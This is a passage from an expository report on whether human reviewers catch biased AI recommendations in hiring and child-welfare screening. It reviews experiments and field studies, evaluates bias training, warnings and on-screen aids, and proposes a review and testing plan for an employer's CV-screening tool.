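Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, ran a much larger experiment at the University of Washington with biased advice about job candidates. They analysed 1,526 rounds of hiring by 528 people. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, and the fifth was plainly unsuited to the job. Names and clubs on the CVs indicated that two of the four qualified candidates were White and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. Anyone who avoided the unsuited candidate had to pick two people from one group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded which group got the majority.

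Participants decided alone in the first round. In the next three, which came in random order, they saw simulated AI recommendations. One set of recommendations was neutral, one leaned towards a group about as much as real language models do, and one named only candidates from a single group. These were the results for well-paid, high-status jobs:

| AI advice | How often the advice favoured White candidates | How often participants chose mostly White candidates |
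|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately in favour of White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Strongly in favour of White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Strongly against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants showed no significant preference when they had no AI advice or neutral advice. When the advice was biased, they followed it up to 90% of the time, meaning that the group the AI favoured got most of the places. When the advice was moderately biased, their choices showed almost exactly the same bias as the AI's.

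In any single round, following the advice was fairly reasonable. The four candidates were equally qualified, so nothing in their CVs contradicted the AI, and the participant had to break the tie. An AI that picked two of the four at random would name both White candidates in one round out of six. Each participant saw the strongly biased advice only once, so they had little reason to suspect bias. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people pass on a bias they cannot see, but weaker evidence that they would ignore a mistake they could see.

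Neither hiring experience nor familiarity with AI in hiring significantly affected people's choices. Participants who thought the recommendations were poor still moved towards them. When the AI strongly favoured non-White candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly White candidates than when they had no advice. Wilson and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people relied less on biased recommendations once they noticed the bias.

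The participants came from an online panel and were paid a fixed rate to hire for imaginary jobs. Few were professional recruiters, so the finding about experience mostly compares people who had done a little hiring with people who had done none. All the candidates were men. The researchers had to discard about a third of the rounds, partly because some participants chose the unsuited candidate and partly because of an error in the recommendations.

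The experiment included an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise like the one that Bai and colleagues adapted for chatbots. Many employers use such tests in unconscious bias training. This one measured how strongly people linked each racial group with high or low status. Some participants took the five-minute test before choosing candidates, and others took it afterwards. Those who took it first were about 13% more likely to choose against the stereotype, for example by picking a Black candidate for a high-status job.

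That 13% was only a trend. In the overall statistical analysis, the order of the tasks affected high-status and low-status jobs differently, but none of the pairwise comparisons was statistically significant. That effect depended on the type of job, not the type of advice, so it doesn't show that taking the test helped people resist a biased AI. Participants may simply have learned from the test that the study was about race, which the researchers had otherwise kept from them. Their scores on the test did not predict their choices.

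### Professionals who knew that the AI could discriminate

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study for the European Commission, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to pay back. They then recruited 1,411 HR and banking professionals in the two countries. Each professional saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

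One group of professionals decided without AI advice. A second had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favouring men and somewhat favouring Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how much each characteristic, including gender, had raised or lowered an applicant's grade.

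Despite the warning, the professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, though they did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by always following their AI, whether it was fair or discriminatory.

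The weak influence still changed who got chosen. On their own, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic AI, the professionals discriminated against both women and Italians. Their own stated preferences on gender and nationality affected their choices about equally in all three groups, so the fair AI did not stop people from acting on their prejudices.

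The Commission's summaries emphasise different halves of this result. EU Policy Lab (2024), a unit in the Commission's research service, wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stressed that overseers were equally likely to follow a fair AI and an unfair one. Both statements are true, but a reader who sees only the second could easily think the overseers approved whatever the AI suggested.

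The researchers then interviewed 13 of the participants and held small workshops with them. The professionals distinguished between their own biases, those of their organisation and those of society. They saw their role as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. If the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. This suggests that a recruiter may recognise an unfair recommendation and still accept it because the employer seems to want it.

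The reviewers also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's were right. Many believed they were better than a machine at judging a person's particular situation. The experiment gave them no chance to show this, because they saw only six facts about each applicant, such as age, income and an interview score, and the AI had used the same kind of information.

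### Staff who chose more fairly than the system

Evidence from real workplaces is more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, an AI system suggested 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter could review or skip the suggestions, then search the database by hand. Recruiters usually contacted about 20 people in total for each job.

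The researchers measured conditional demographic parity, which here means the share of available women who were on a list divided by the share of available men who were on it. A score of 1 means the shares are equal.

| List of candidates | Parity score |
|---|---|
| The AI's top suggestions | 0.699 |
| People contacted when the recruiter skipped the suggestions | 0.813 |
| People contacted from the AI's suggestions | 0.791 |
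| People the recruiter found by hand after looking at the suggestions | 0.876 |
| All people contacted when the recruiter looked at the suggestions | 0.854 |

If Jobindex had automatically contacted the AI's top suggestions, a woman's chance of hearing about a job would have been about 70% of a man's. When recruiters chose whom to contact, it was 81% to 85%. The recruiters' choices became fairer as they paid more attention to each candidate. Among the AI's suggestions, the fairness score was 0.734 for candidates whose entries they saw, 0.783 for those whose details they opened and 0.854 for those they contacted.

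The recruiters achieved this without any label to show them that the AI favoured men, because Jobindex hides names, photos, birth dates and gender from them. Kaya and Bogers suggest that some may have been aiming for a diverse list, consciously or not, and a CV can still hint at gender. The recruiters may also have judged relevance differently from the AI, which may have learned from a period when recruiters could see names and photos. Differences between individual recruiters explained only 2.7% of the variation in the scores, so the result does not seem to depend on a few people who are good at spotting bias.

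The table doesn't prove that looking at the AI's suggestions makes a recruiter fairer. Recruiters chose when to use the suggestions, partly based on the industry and how difficult the job seemed, so the jobs with and without AI may have differed from the start. It is safer to compare the AI's choices with the recruiters' choices for the same jobs. Where recruiters looked at the suggestions, the AI's top choices scored 0.710 and the people the recruiters picked from its list scored 0.791.

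A score closer to 1 isn't always better either. The main analysis compares women and men across the whole database, so the score also depends on which jobs employers advertised. When the researchers compared people within the same occupation, men still had the advantage in 85% of the 87 categories. The score was 0.49 in property service and 0.73 in childcare, where most of the CVs came from women. The researchers also didn't know whom the employers hired.

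Earlier evidence that staff can improve on a biased system comes from child protection. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its hotline workers a tool that scores reports of possible abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. The workers use the score, the call and the family's records to decide whether to send an investigator. For a time, a software fault made some of the scores wrong, and De-Arteaga and colleagues used this to test whether workers could tell which ones. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. Most of the errors were small, and the researchers did not find that the tool had significantly changed racial disparities.

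Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, estimated what would have happened if a child welfare screening tool had decided alone which children to investigate. It would have selected 67.9% of the Black children and 50.0% of the white children, a gap of 17.9 points. The workers who used the tool investigated 50.2% of the Black children and 43.1% of the white children, a gap of 7.1 points. The researchers calculated these figures to correct an earlier analysis after the county sent them better data. Both analyses found that the workers reduced the racial gap, but the result on accuracy reversed. In the first analysis the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the workers, and in the second it was 2 points less accurate.

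A smaller gap does not prove that the workers made the right decisions, because nobody knows which of the families they didn't visit needed a visit. A randomised trial in Colorado comes closer to testing whether such decisions are right. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, followed 4,681 children reported to child protection. Teams of about five workers could consult a similar score for about half of the families, chosen at random. Children in these families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

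The teams did not follow the score mechanically. Their notes suggest that the score drew their attention to other facts, such as a recent change in the family's circumstances. Teams with the tool also investigated low-scoring Black children less often than teams without it did, at a rate close to that for other low-scoring children. Here the algorithm appears to have corrected a bias in the staff. Only about 4% of the children were Black, fewer than 200, so the researchers urge caution about that result.

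### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement disappears if a reviewed decision is treated as a mixture of the system's choice and the one the staff would have made alone:

final result = w × system's result + (1 − w) × staff's own result

The weight w is 1 if staff copy the system and 0 if they ignore it. In the Washington experiment, participants chose mostly white candidates 49% of the time on their own and 90% of the time when the AI always favoured them, so w was about 0.8. When the advice was moderately biased, w was about 1. In Allegheny County, the gap between Black and white children was 7.8 points before the tool arrived and 7.1 points afterwards. The tool alone would have produced a gap of 17.9 points, so w was close to zero. This estimate is rough because the county's cases also changed from year to year.

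Review can therefore reduce a system's bias if the staff's own choices are fairer and they give those choices enough weight. The Allegheny workers could keep the tool's racial gap out of their decisions without detecting it, by deciding much as they had before. In the Commission's study, by contrast, the professionals' own choices favoured Germans, so ignoring the fair AI preserved that bias.

The weights may differ partly because the stakes do. A child-protection worker's mistake may leave a child in danger, whereas the Washington participants risked nothing. But stakes alone are not enough. The doctors who decided which patients got extra care had real patients, yet they barely changed the racial mix the software produced. The British hiring manager who only glanced at the candidates marked red was also making real decisions.

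Time probably matters more in hiring. The Washington participants had less than a minute for each CV. In Denmark, the parity scores varied from month to month, and Kaya and Bogers think this may be because Jobindex tells recruiters to spend less time on each job in busy periods, though they did not test that directly. The Colorado teams discussed each family together until they all agreed, and the racial and other disparities shrank more in the larger teams.

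The best explanation seems to be access to other information. Hotline workers had heard the caller's allegation, which the Colorado tool did not use, and Danish recruiters could search the whole database themselves. In the two experiments, people had little or no information that the AI lacked. A reviewer who sees only the tool's inputs and its answer has few grounds for disagreeing. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, similarly treats human review as weak evidence of a safeguard unless people have the time, authority and information to correct the system.

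Overruling the system more often does not always lead to better decisions, however. The same review cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who made more exceptions to a job test's results tended to hire worse employees. It can be hard to tell whether a particular exception was a mistake. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, points out that judging whether a machine has unduly swayed a reviewer requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. In hiring, people may disagree about that even when they have all the facts.

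The studies also differ in whether the decision-makers could see who belonged to which group. They could in the Washington and Commission experiments, but this did not protect the applicants. The Danish recruiters were not shown gender, and their lists were fairer than the AI's. Hiding gender makes it harder for recruiters to act on their own prejudice, but it also prevents them from keeping even a rough tally of how the tool treats women. Kaya and Bogers could measure the gap only because they had gender data that the recruiters did not see, and inferred the rest from first names.

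## Designing the training and the review work

Most medium and large American employers run diversity training (Chang, Milkman and colleagues, 2019, *The mixed effects of online diversity training*). A course is easy to buy, but it doesn't change the daily work. An employer can also warn reviewers about a particular tool, add on-screen aids, or reorganise the review so that reviewers have the time, information and authority to disagree with the tool.

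### Courses on bias in general

Unconscious bias training assumes that people make automatic associations, for example between men and leadership, and that these associations influence their decisions without their intending it. If so, a course that weakens the associations should lead to fairer decisions.

Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019) tested both steps in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, which pools 492 studies with 87,418 participants. Most of the studies concerned relations between social groups, and most measured associations with the implicit association test. The evidence supported the first step, but the effects were small. The most effective procedures for weakening an association shifted it by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations.

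Weakening people's associations mostly failed to change their behaviour. Procedures that directly weakened an association changed behaviour by 0.1 standard deviations, so the average person who went through one would behave better than about 54% of those who had not. Other attempts to weaken associations had no clear effect on behaviour. Changes in associations did not explain changes in behaviour, although poor measurement could have hidden a link.

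These were mostly short laboratory exercises. In 82% of the samples, all participants were students. Only 17% included a measure of behaviour, and fewer than 7% followed people over time. In the University of Arkansas' *Research Examines the Link Between Unconscious Bias and Behavior*, Forscher contrasts this with the popular assumption that the effects of such training last. *Twenty Years After Implicit Association Test*, an editorial on the research, says that test scores predict behaviour only weakly and add almost nothing to predictions based on what people say about their own attitudes. An employer therefore can't take a better score as proof that its recruiters will treat applicants more fairly.

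Chang and colleagues ran an experiment at a global company. The company invited 10,983 employees to take an online course on inclusive leadership, and 3,016 people from 63 countries started it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to either an hour-long course on stereotyping or a similar-looking course on listening and psychological safety. The stereotyping course used the best available methods. Employees took an implicit association test, got feedback on it, learned ways to counter stereotypes and practised them on workplace scenarios.

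At the end of the course, employees expressed more support for women (by 0.15 standard deviations) and were more willing to admit that they were as biased as other people (by 0.22 standard deviations). Some may have given the answers they thought the company wanted.

To measure behaviour, the company sent employees three requests over the following months without mentioning the course. It asked whom they wanted to mentor over coffee, which colleagues deserved recognition, and whether they would talk to a new hire, who was a man for some employees and a woman for others. Across the whole workforce, the course did not significantly change how employees treated women in any of the three. The exceptions came mostly from groups the course was meant to help. For every five American women who took it, one more woman got an invitation to coffee, often because the inviter wanted advice from a senior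 colleague. American employees from racial minorities nominated more minority colleagues for recognition, while White employees did not.

Chang and colleagues found no backlash, but everyone in the study had volunteered. Behaviour changed most in groups that already had favourable attitudes towards women. This kind of course may therefore have the least effect on the recruiters whose decisions most need to change.

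Other reviews are more favourable. *Expanding Workplace Inclusion of Employees Who Are Parents of Children with Disabilities* cites a meta-analysis of 260 samples in which the best programmes taught skills as well as awareness, ran over several sessions and combined different ways of learning. *Competence development among healthcare professionals through an online diversity training* covers 23 studies, only three of which found no effect. However, many of the gains it describes are self-reported skills, and people can feel more competent without making different decisions. General teaching can give recruiters the vocabulary to discuss a problem, but an hour is probably enough for that. The remaining time is better spent on the tool and the job.

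### Brief warnings

A warning takes seconds and can appear just before someone uses a system. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested one in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. The warning told people that language models can sound confident, that someone can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. The first used GPT-4.1 to discuss housing, and the second used Grok 4.5 to discuss one of 15 topics. Without a warning, people moved about 8 points towards the chatbot's side on a 100-point scale, and a warning cut that movement by 48%. Telling people in advance which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference. Trust in generative AI as a whole did not fall significantly among people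 who were warned, so they had not simply turned against the technology.

Orchinik and Rand note that warnings may work differently in other domains, and there are good reasons to expect this in hiring. Someone discussing housing policy already has an opinion, whereas a recruiter opening a CV has none. A suspicious reader can look for gaps in a chatbot's arguments, but a recruiter who sees only "do not recommend" has no argument to examine. The experiments also counted any smaller change of mind as protection, whether or not the chatbot had a good point. In hiring, this is a problem because a recruiter who gives less weight to every recommendation will ignore good advice along with bad.

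A recruiter who has been accurately warned that a tool makes mistakes about a group still does not know which applicants it got wrong. In the CV example, the tool rejects 248 people from group B, 24 of whom are qualified. Overturning rejections at random would let in about nine unqualified people for every qualified one.

The most direct evidence is discouraging, because even after a warning, professionals in the European Commission's experiment followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one. Warnings may work better for a chatbot that summarises applications, because the recruiter can compare its summary with the CV.

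### Aids on the screen

An aid can give more detail than a warning, for example by showing how strongly a system favours one group. Daish and colleagues tested such an aid at Swansea University with 48 Americans who were not parole professionals. Each participant decided whether to grant parole to a series of candidates. They did this alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias and the features that contributed to it. The researchers had altered the candidates' records so that sex and ethnicity had no connection with reoffending.

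They then compared each participant's accuracy for men and women, and for Black and White candidates. The gaps shrank as participants got more help, and the researchers concluded that the charts made decisions fairer. But participants also made more decisions in each successive condition, and small samples produce large gaps by chance. If someone judges four men and four women, a single mistake changes one group's accuracy by 25 percentage points. The last column below shows the average gap expected from an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time, roughly the participants' accuracy throughout.

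| Condition | Decisions per person | Average gap by sex | Average gap by ethnicity | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 24 points | 27 points | 27 points |
| With AI recommendation | 16 | 17 points | 17 points | 19 points |
| With recommendation and chart | 32 | 11 points | 11 points | 14 points |

The extra decisions alone would produce about the same improvement by chance. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers did not matter, but the match is so close that the experiment is weak evidence for the charts.

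The charts also contained no real information, because the researchers generated them with random numbers. The recommendations were right only half the time. Participants agreed with the AI about as often with the chart (57%) as without it (59%), and they found the system harder to use. A better test would show real bias figures to working professionals and give them the same number of decisions in each condition.

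*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which explanations led people to place more trust in wrong recommendations.

Some aids address the prompts users write. Penn State's *Prompt coaching tool raises user awareness of bias in generative AI systems* (2026) describes an experiment with 344 users of an image generator. One group got coaching on making their prompts more inclusive, another on making them more detailed, and a third got none. When someone asked for beautiful girls in a forest, the inclusive coach warned that the prompt defined female beauty by looks, and it suggested "enchanting individuals in a forest" instead.

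People with this coach reported more awareness of bias than those without coaching, and more confidence in their prompts than either of the other groups. They also found the experience more frustrating than people without coaching did. Some resented what felt like "a slap on the wrist", and others complained that the system criticised their prompt and then drew a biased picture anyway. The coach even raised concerns about a request for "a cute toad". These gains are self-reported, so they don't show that users made pictures that were less stereotyped.

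False alarms are hard to avoid when most prompts are harmless. Suppose 50 of 1,000 prompts would lead to a stereotyped picture, and the coach flags 90% of those and 10% of the others. It would give 45 justified warnings and 95 false ones, and users may soon learn to dismiss them. The researchers suggest tailoring the coach to the context and letting users switch it off. Tailoring seems the better fix for an employer, since the people who most need the coach may be the first to switch it off.

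### Judging first and practising on known cases

Reviewers can also form their own view before they see the system's recommendation. Green considers this promising and cites experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm after making a preliminary decision. A recruiter who has already noted why an applicant suits the job can weigh those reasons against a "do not recommend" from the system.

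Recording the first judgement also shows how much the tool changes people's judgements. But judging first doesn't remove the recruiter's own prejudice. It may also protect less over time, because people who work with a biased system can absorb its bias and bring it to their first judgements. A busy recruiter may enter a careless first answer just to reach the recommendation, so it helps to ask the recruiter which of the job's requirements the applicant meets.

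Practice should teach recruiters when to trust the tool, but experience alone may not be enough. An article on human oversight in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. In ordinary hiring, recruiters seldom find out whether a rejection was wrong. A trainer can provide that feedback by using old applications that a panel has already judged against the job's requirements, and explaining the panel's decision after each one. Many of the tool's recommendations in the exercise should be right, so that a recruiter can't do well by overruling everything. This kind of practice is sensible, but researchers have yet to show that it helps recruiters catch a biased tool.

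The labelling experiment mentioned earlier, from *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), suggests which errors staff should practise catching. Participants saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that had supposedly come from an AI, and judged whether the figure was correct. They caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong place in the table, but only 31% of the errors that couldn't be spotted without understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure.

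A recruiter who doesn't know that a foreign certificate is equivalent to the national one is in a similar position. The recruiter can read the CV carefully and still find nothing wrong with the tool's "do not recommend". Teaching recruiters what the job really requires, and which unfamiliar qualifications meet the requirement, may catch more unfair rejections than another hour on the psychology of prejudice.

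A few striking examples are unlikely to be enough. Some participants saw three wrong figures at the start and others saw three correct ones, but the two groups judged the rest about equally well.

### Effort, time and written reasons

Many organisations ask for a written reason when someone overrules a system. Beck and colleagues tested a similar requirement by having half of their participants type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. The extra work made people miss more errors but reject fewer correct figures. It slightly raised overall accuracy (68% compared with 66%), but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

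Requiring a written reason may therefore discourage careless overrides as well as justified ones. In CV screening, a recruiter who wrongly overrules a rejection adds one unnecessary interview, but when a recruiter wrongly accepts a rejection, a qualified person loses a chance at the job and nobody finds out. It makes little sense to put the extra work only on recruiters who overrule rejections. The employer can ask for the same short reason whatever the recruiter decides.

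Beck and colleagues suggest having one group mark errors and another correct them. An employer could let a recruiter send a doubtful case to a colleague with one click.

Recording reasons is still useful because people can introduce bias when they overrule a system. Green cites studies in which American judges often rejected a risk tool's advice to release defendants and were often harsher on Black defendants than on White defendants with the same score. Without a record of reasons, an employer can't tell whether recruiters overrule the tool because of the job's requirements or because of the applicant's group.

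The evidence on whether taking more time improves accuracy is mixed. In Beck and colleagues' data, the time people took had almost no simple correlation with their accuracy. After adjustment for other factors, slower people were more accurate, missing fewer errors but raising more false alarms. Extra time probably helps only when there is something to check. Too little time is more clearly harmful. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that people may accept an output unchecked when a task demands more than they can process.

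In Beck and colleagues' experiment, a bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants had no effect. People who were sceptical of AI did better, but that is not enough reason for an employer to pick sceptics as reviewers. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, and doubt helps when a system is wrong more than half the time. With a tool that is usually right, sceptics might do more harm by rejecting good advice.

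### Authority and a place to report patterns

Reviewers also respond to signals about what the employer wants. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the causes of overreliance include organisations that treat AI as authoritative and screens that make accepting an output effortless. The professionals in the Commission's study put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, so telling recruiters that they may overrule the tool is probably not enough. Managers can say in writing that the company wants to hear about unfair recommendations, and can review recruiters' performance without counting how often they agree with the tool.

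Requiring a minimum number of overrides would be just as unwise, because it would force recruiters with a good tool to make mistakes. Some official guidance treats constant agreement with a system as a sign that nobody is really deciding. Green replies that if a system needs frequent overruling, the organisation should improve it or stop using it.

Recruiters need somewhere to report suspicions that a single case can't prove. Suppose six recruiters each see the tool reject a strong applicant who has had a career break. Alone, each would see an oddity and move on. If all six report it to the same analyst, the analyst can test for a pattern, for example by running the same CVs through the tool with and without the break. The analyst should tell the recruiters the result, because people soon stop reporting if nothing seems to come of it.

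### The argument that oversight can make matters worse

All these measures make sense only if human review is worth improving, and Green argues that relying on it can do harm. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. They are generally based on the assumption that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but most of the research Green reviews suggests that people can't do so reliably.

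One reason is that organisations usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions. Green writes that training can reduce automation bias but can't eliminate it.

Green adds that a check that doesn't work gives false comfort. An agency can justify adopting a flawed system by saying that a person will review its output, then blame that person when something goes wrong. After the wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief and the companies behind the face-recognition system blamed the investigators. But the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

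Green finds a similar problem in *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS when sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion to guard against the software's errors, and it upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is pointless if it can't change any sentence, and that if it can, the court should have asked whether the software was good enough to do so.

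The article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the EU AI Act was still a proposal, accepts much of this but holds that oversight can work. It mentions child-welfare staff who corrected wrong advice. It proposes randomised trials for each high-risk use, to test whether people can follow good recommendations and reject bad ones. If reviewers can't prevent a system's bias, nobody should use the system in that form.

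Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) defend oversight on wider grounds in *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness*. A person, unlike a machine, can answer for a decision, and can take account of circumstances that the data leave out. A teacher may discover, for example, that a pupil with falling marks is caring for younger siblings. They accept that overseers may lack time or knowledge, or may rely too much on the system, but an extra safeguard still seems preferable to them. They criticise the AI Act for saying too little about how organisations should arrange oversight and how long it should last.

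Evidence published since Green wrote has weakened the claim that people can't improve on an algorithm. Danish recruiters contacted a more balanced group than their AI suggested, and child-protection teams in Colorado made better use of a score than a simple cut-off would have. Both had information that the algorithm lacked. Green's point about blame still stands, and it applies to an employer that gives recruiters two minutes per CV and then disciplines them for missing a biased rejection.

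Green and the defenders largely agree that an agency should test the review before relying on it. Green would start with laypeople in a laboratory, continue with the professionals who will use the system, and adopt the system only if their decisions improve. The public or an elected body would have to approve the system before its first use, and the agency would then keep checking overrides for racial disparities.

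A trial can't settle their remaining disagreement. Green considers some systems, such as police face recognition, unjust even if reviewers catch every error, and fears that better review would make these systems harder to oppose.

### A plan for the CV-screening employer

In the CV example, ten recruiters read all 1,000 applications, so the tool saves them no reading and is worth having only if it improves their decisions. The employer can test this before introducing the tool. Each recruiter judges 40 old applications that a panel has already assessed, and sees the tool's recommendation for a random half of them. That gives 200 judgements with the tool and 200 without. A trial of this size can reliably detect only a difference of about 14 percentage points or more, but it could reveal a serious problem. If decisions get worse with the tool, or if qualified people from group B are rejected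 more often with it, the employer leaves it switched off.

The recruiters' training could take five hours. No study has established the right amount, so these times are only a starting point.

1. **The tool (one hour).** Recruiters learn that it was trained on managers' past decisions, which kinds of applicant it tends to miss, and why they can't judge from their own 100 files whether it treats two groups equally.
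2. **The job (two hours).** They go through the requirements, the foreign and less common qualifications that meet them, and things that say little about ability, such as a career break.
3. **Practice (two hours).** They judge about 20 applications with known answers. The tool is wrong about a third of them, and the trainer discusses each answer straight away. A shorter exercise follows every three months and after each change to the tool.

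In daily work, a recruiter first ticks the requirements that an applicant meets and records "invite" or "reject". The tool shows its recommendation only after that. The recruiter then makes a final decision, which takes the same number of clicks whether or not it agrees with the tool. With one more click, the recruiter can send a doubtful case to a colleague, who sees neither the first judgement nor the recommendation. At six minutes per application, the first reading takes ten hours per recruiter. If recruiters send a tenth of the cases to a colleague, the second reading adds ten hours for the whole team.

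An analyst does the work that no recruiter can do from single files. The analyst has data on applicants' groups, which the recruiters don't see, and compares the groups at three points for each job. The results might look like this:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool recommends | 50% | 38% | 12 points |
| Recruiters would invite, before seeing the recommendation | 47% | 43% | 4 points |
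| Recruiters invite in the end | 49% | 39% | 10 points |

Here the recruiters' first judgements differ little between the groups, but seeing the tool's recommendations moves the gap in their decisions three quarters of the way towards the tool's own gap. Hiding the recommendations would remove most of the gap, while more training on prejudice would not address its cause. If the first judgements already differed by 12 points, hiding the recommendations would change little, and the analyst would then look at the recruiters' reasons and at whether the two groups' qualifications differ. If the gap in first judgements grows from month to month, the recruiters may be learning the tool's bias.

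The analyst also investigates the recruiters' reports and tests the tool with matched CVs after every update.

The analyst can hide the recommendations immediately, without asking the head of recruitment. The employer sets the grounds for doing this in advance, such as an impact ratio below 0.8 that chance is unlikely to explain, a failed test with matched CVs, or an update that nobody has tested. On the figures above, the first of these would apply in the tool's first round of hiring. Only a senior manager who is not responsible for filling posts quickly can switch the recommendations back on, and that manager must explain in writing either the gap or what has changed.

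Recruiters judge every application before they see the tool's recommendation, so hiring can continue while the tool is off. A mistaken pause therefore does little harm, which makes it easier for the analyst to act on early evidence.

The employer also puts in writing who is responsible for what. Recruiters are responsible for reading each application properly against the requirements, the analyst for looking for gaps between groups, and the senior manager for the decision to keep using the tool. If the tool turns out to have disadvantaged group B for a year, the employer can't blame a recruiter who saw only 40 of that group's applications.

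## Checking whether the training worked

After five hours of training, the employer will want to know whether its recruiters catch more of the tool's unfair recommendations. The easiest figures to collect are attendance, quiz scores and self-rated confidence, but none of them measures this.

### Attendance, quizzes and confidence

Some of the best evidence on whether attending training changes behaviour comes from security training, because employers often test staff with fake phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a harmful link. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed ten such emails that a San Diego health system sent to more than 19,500 employees over eight months. They found no significant link between how recently people had completed the compulsory annual course and whether they clicked. Most of those who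 clicked got a short lesson immediately, but over half of these lessons ended within ten seconds.

Quiz scores often improve after a course, but the gain may not last. In earlier studies that Ho and colleagues review, people did better on security quizzes right after training, but four to five months later they did no better than before the training.

People who are confident in their AI literacy can understand an AI tool less well than people who are not. In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) asked 410 HR managers in Germany to rate their own AI literacy, for example whether they could explain how AI applications make decisions. The managers, randomly split into three groups, then saw a dashboard that ranked job applicants, modelled on a commercial product, and judged five factual statements about it. Those who rated their literacy as high averaged 1.98 to 2.48 correct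 answers, depending on the group, while those who rated it as low averaged 2.70 to 2.93.

Each manager then saw a version of the dashboard with an added explanation. Managers who saw a list of the ranking criteria found the dashboard clearer and more trustworthy on average, but their scores on the factual questions fell at every level of literacy. An employer that asked only for their opinions would have concluded that the explanation worked.

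Kalff and Simbeck suspect overconfidence. People familiar with such tools may also have filled in details the dashboard did not show, since "you can't tell" was one of the possible answers. Nobody in the study took a course, so the study doesn't show that training makes people overconfident, but it is a good reason not to let recruiters grade themselves.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a course in which people act as a language model being trained. One exercise shows how a model picks up the stereotype that nurses are women. Among 274 American adults, those who took the course rated their AI literacy at 55.2 out of 70 on average, compared with 51.4 for those who watched a video on the history of AI.

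The researchers also measured behaviour by having participants talk to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, asked for money without giving a cause, or steered them towards a particular hotel. The course cut the chatbot's odds of success by 42%. But participants became less likely to give to the charity as well as to the request with no stated cause, so the course may partly have made them harder to persuade of anything. The study did not test whether they could recognise a biased output.

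### Planting known cases in the work

Airports have a more direct way to test staff. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes software that inserts pictures of fictional threats into luggage X-rays at unpredictable moments. Screeners learn immediately whether they caught the item. *Human review*, part of the British regulator ICO's guidance on AI audits, suggests a similar "mystery shopping" exercise that uses deliberately misleading information.

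An employer can test recruiters by adding invented applications to their work, each with a recommendation that a panel has judged to be biased or sound. A biased recommendation might be to reject someone who meets every requirement but has had a career break, while a sound one might be to reject someone who lacks a required licence. Both kinds should include applicants from both groups. If every biased case involved group B and every sound one involved group A, a recruiter could get a perfect score by objecting to every recommendation about group B.

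Recruiters should know that the employer runs such tests, but not which applications are invented. The employer also has to remove the invented applications before sending invitations, so that they don't take interview places from real people.

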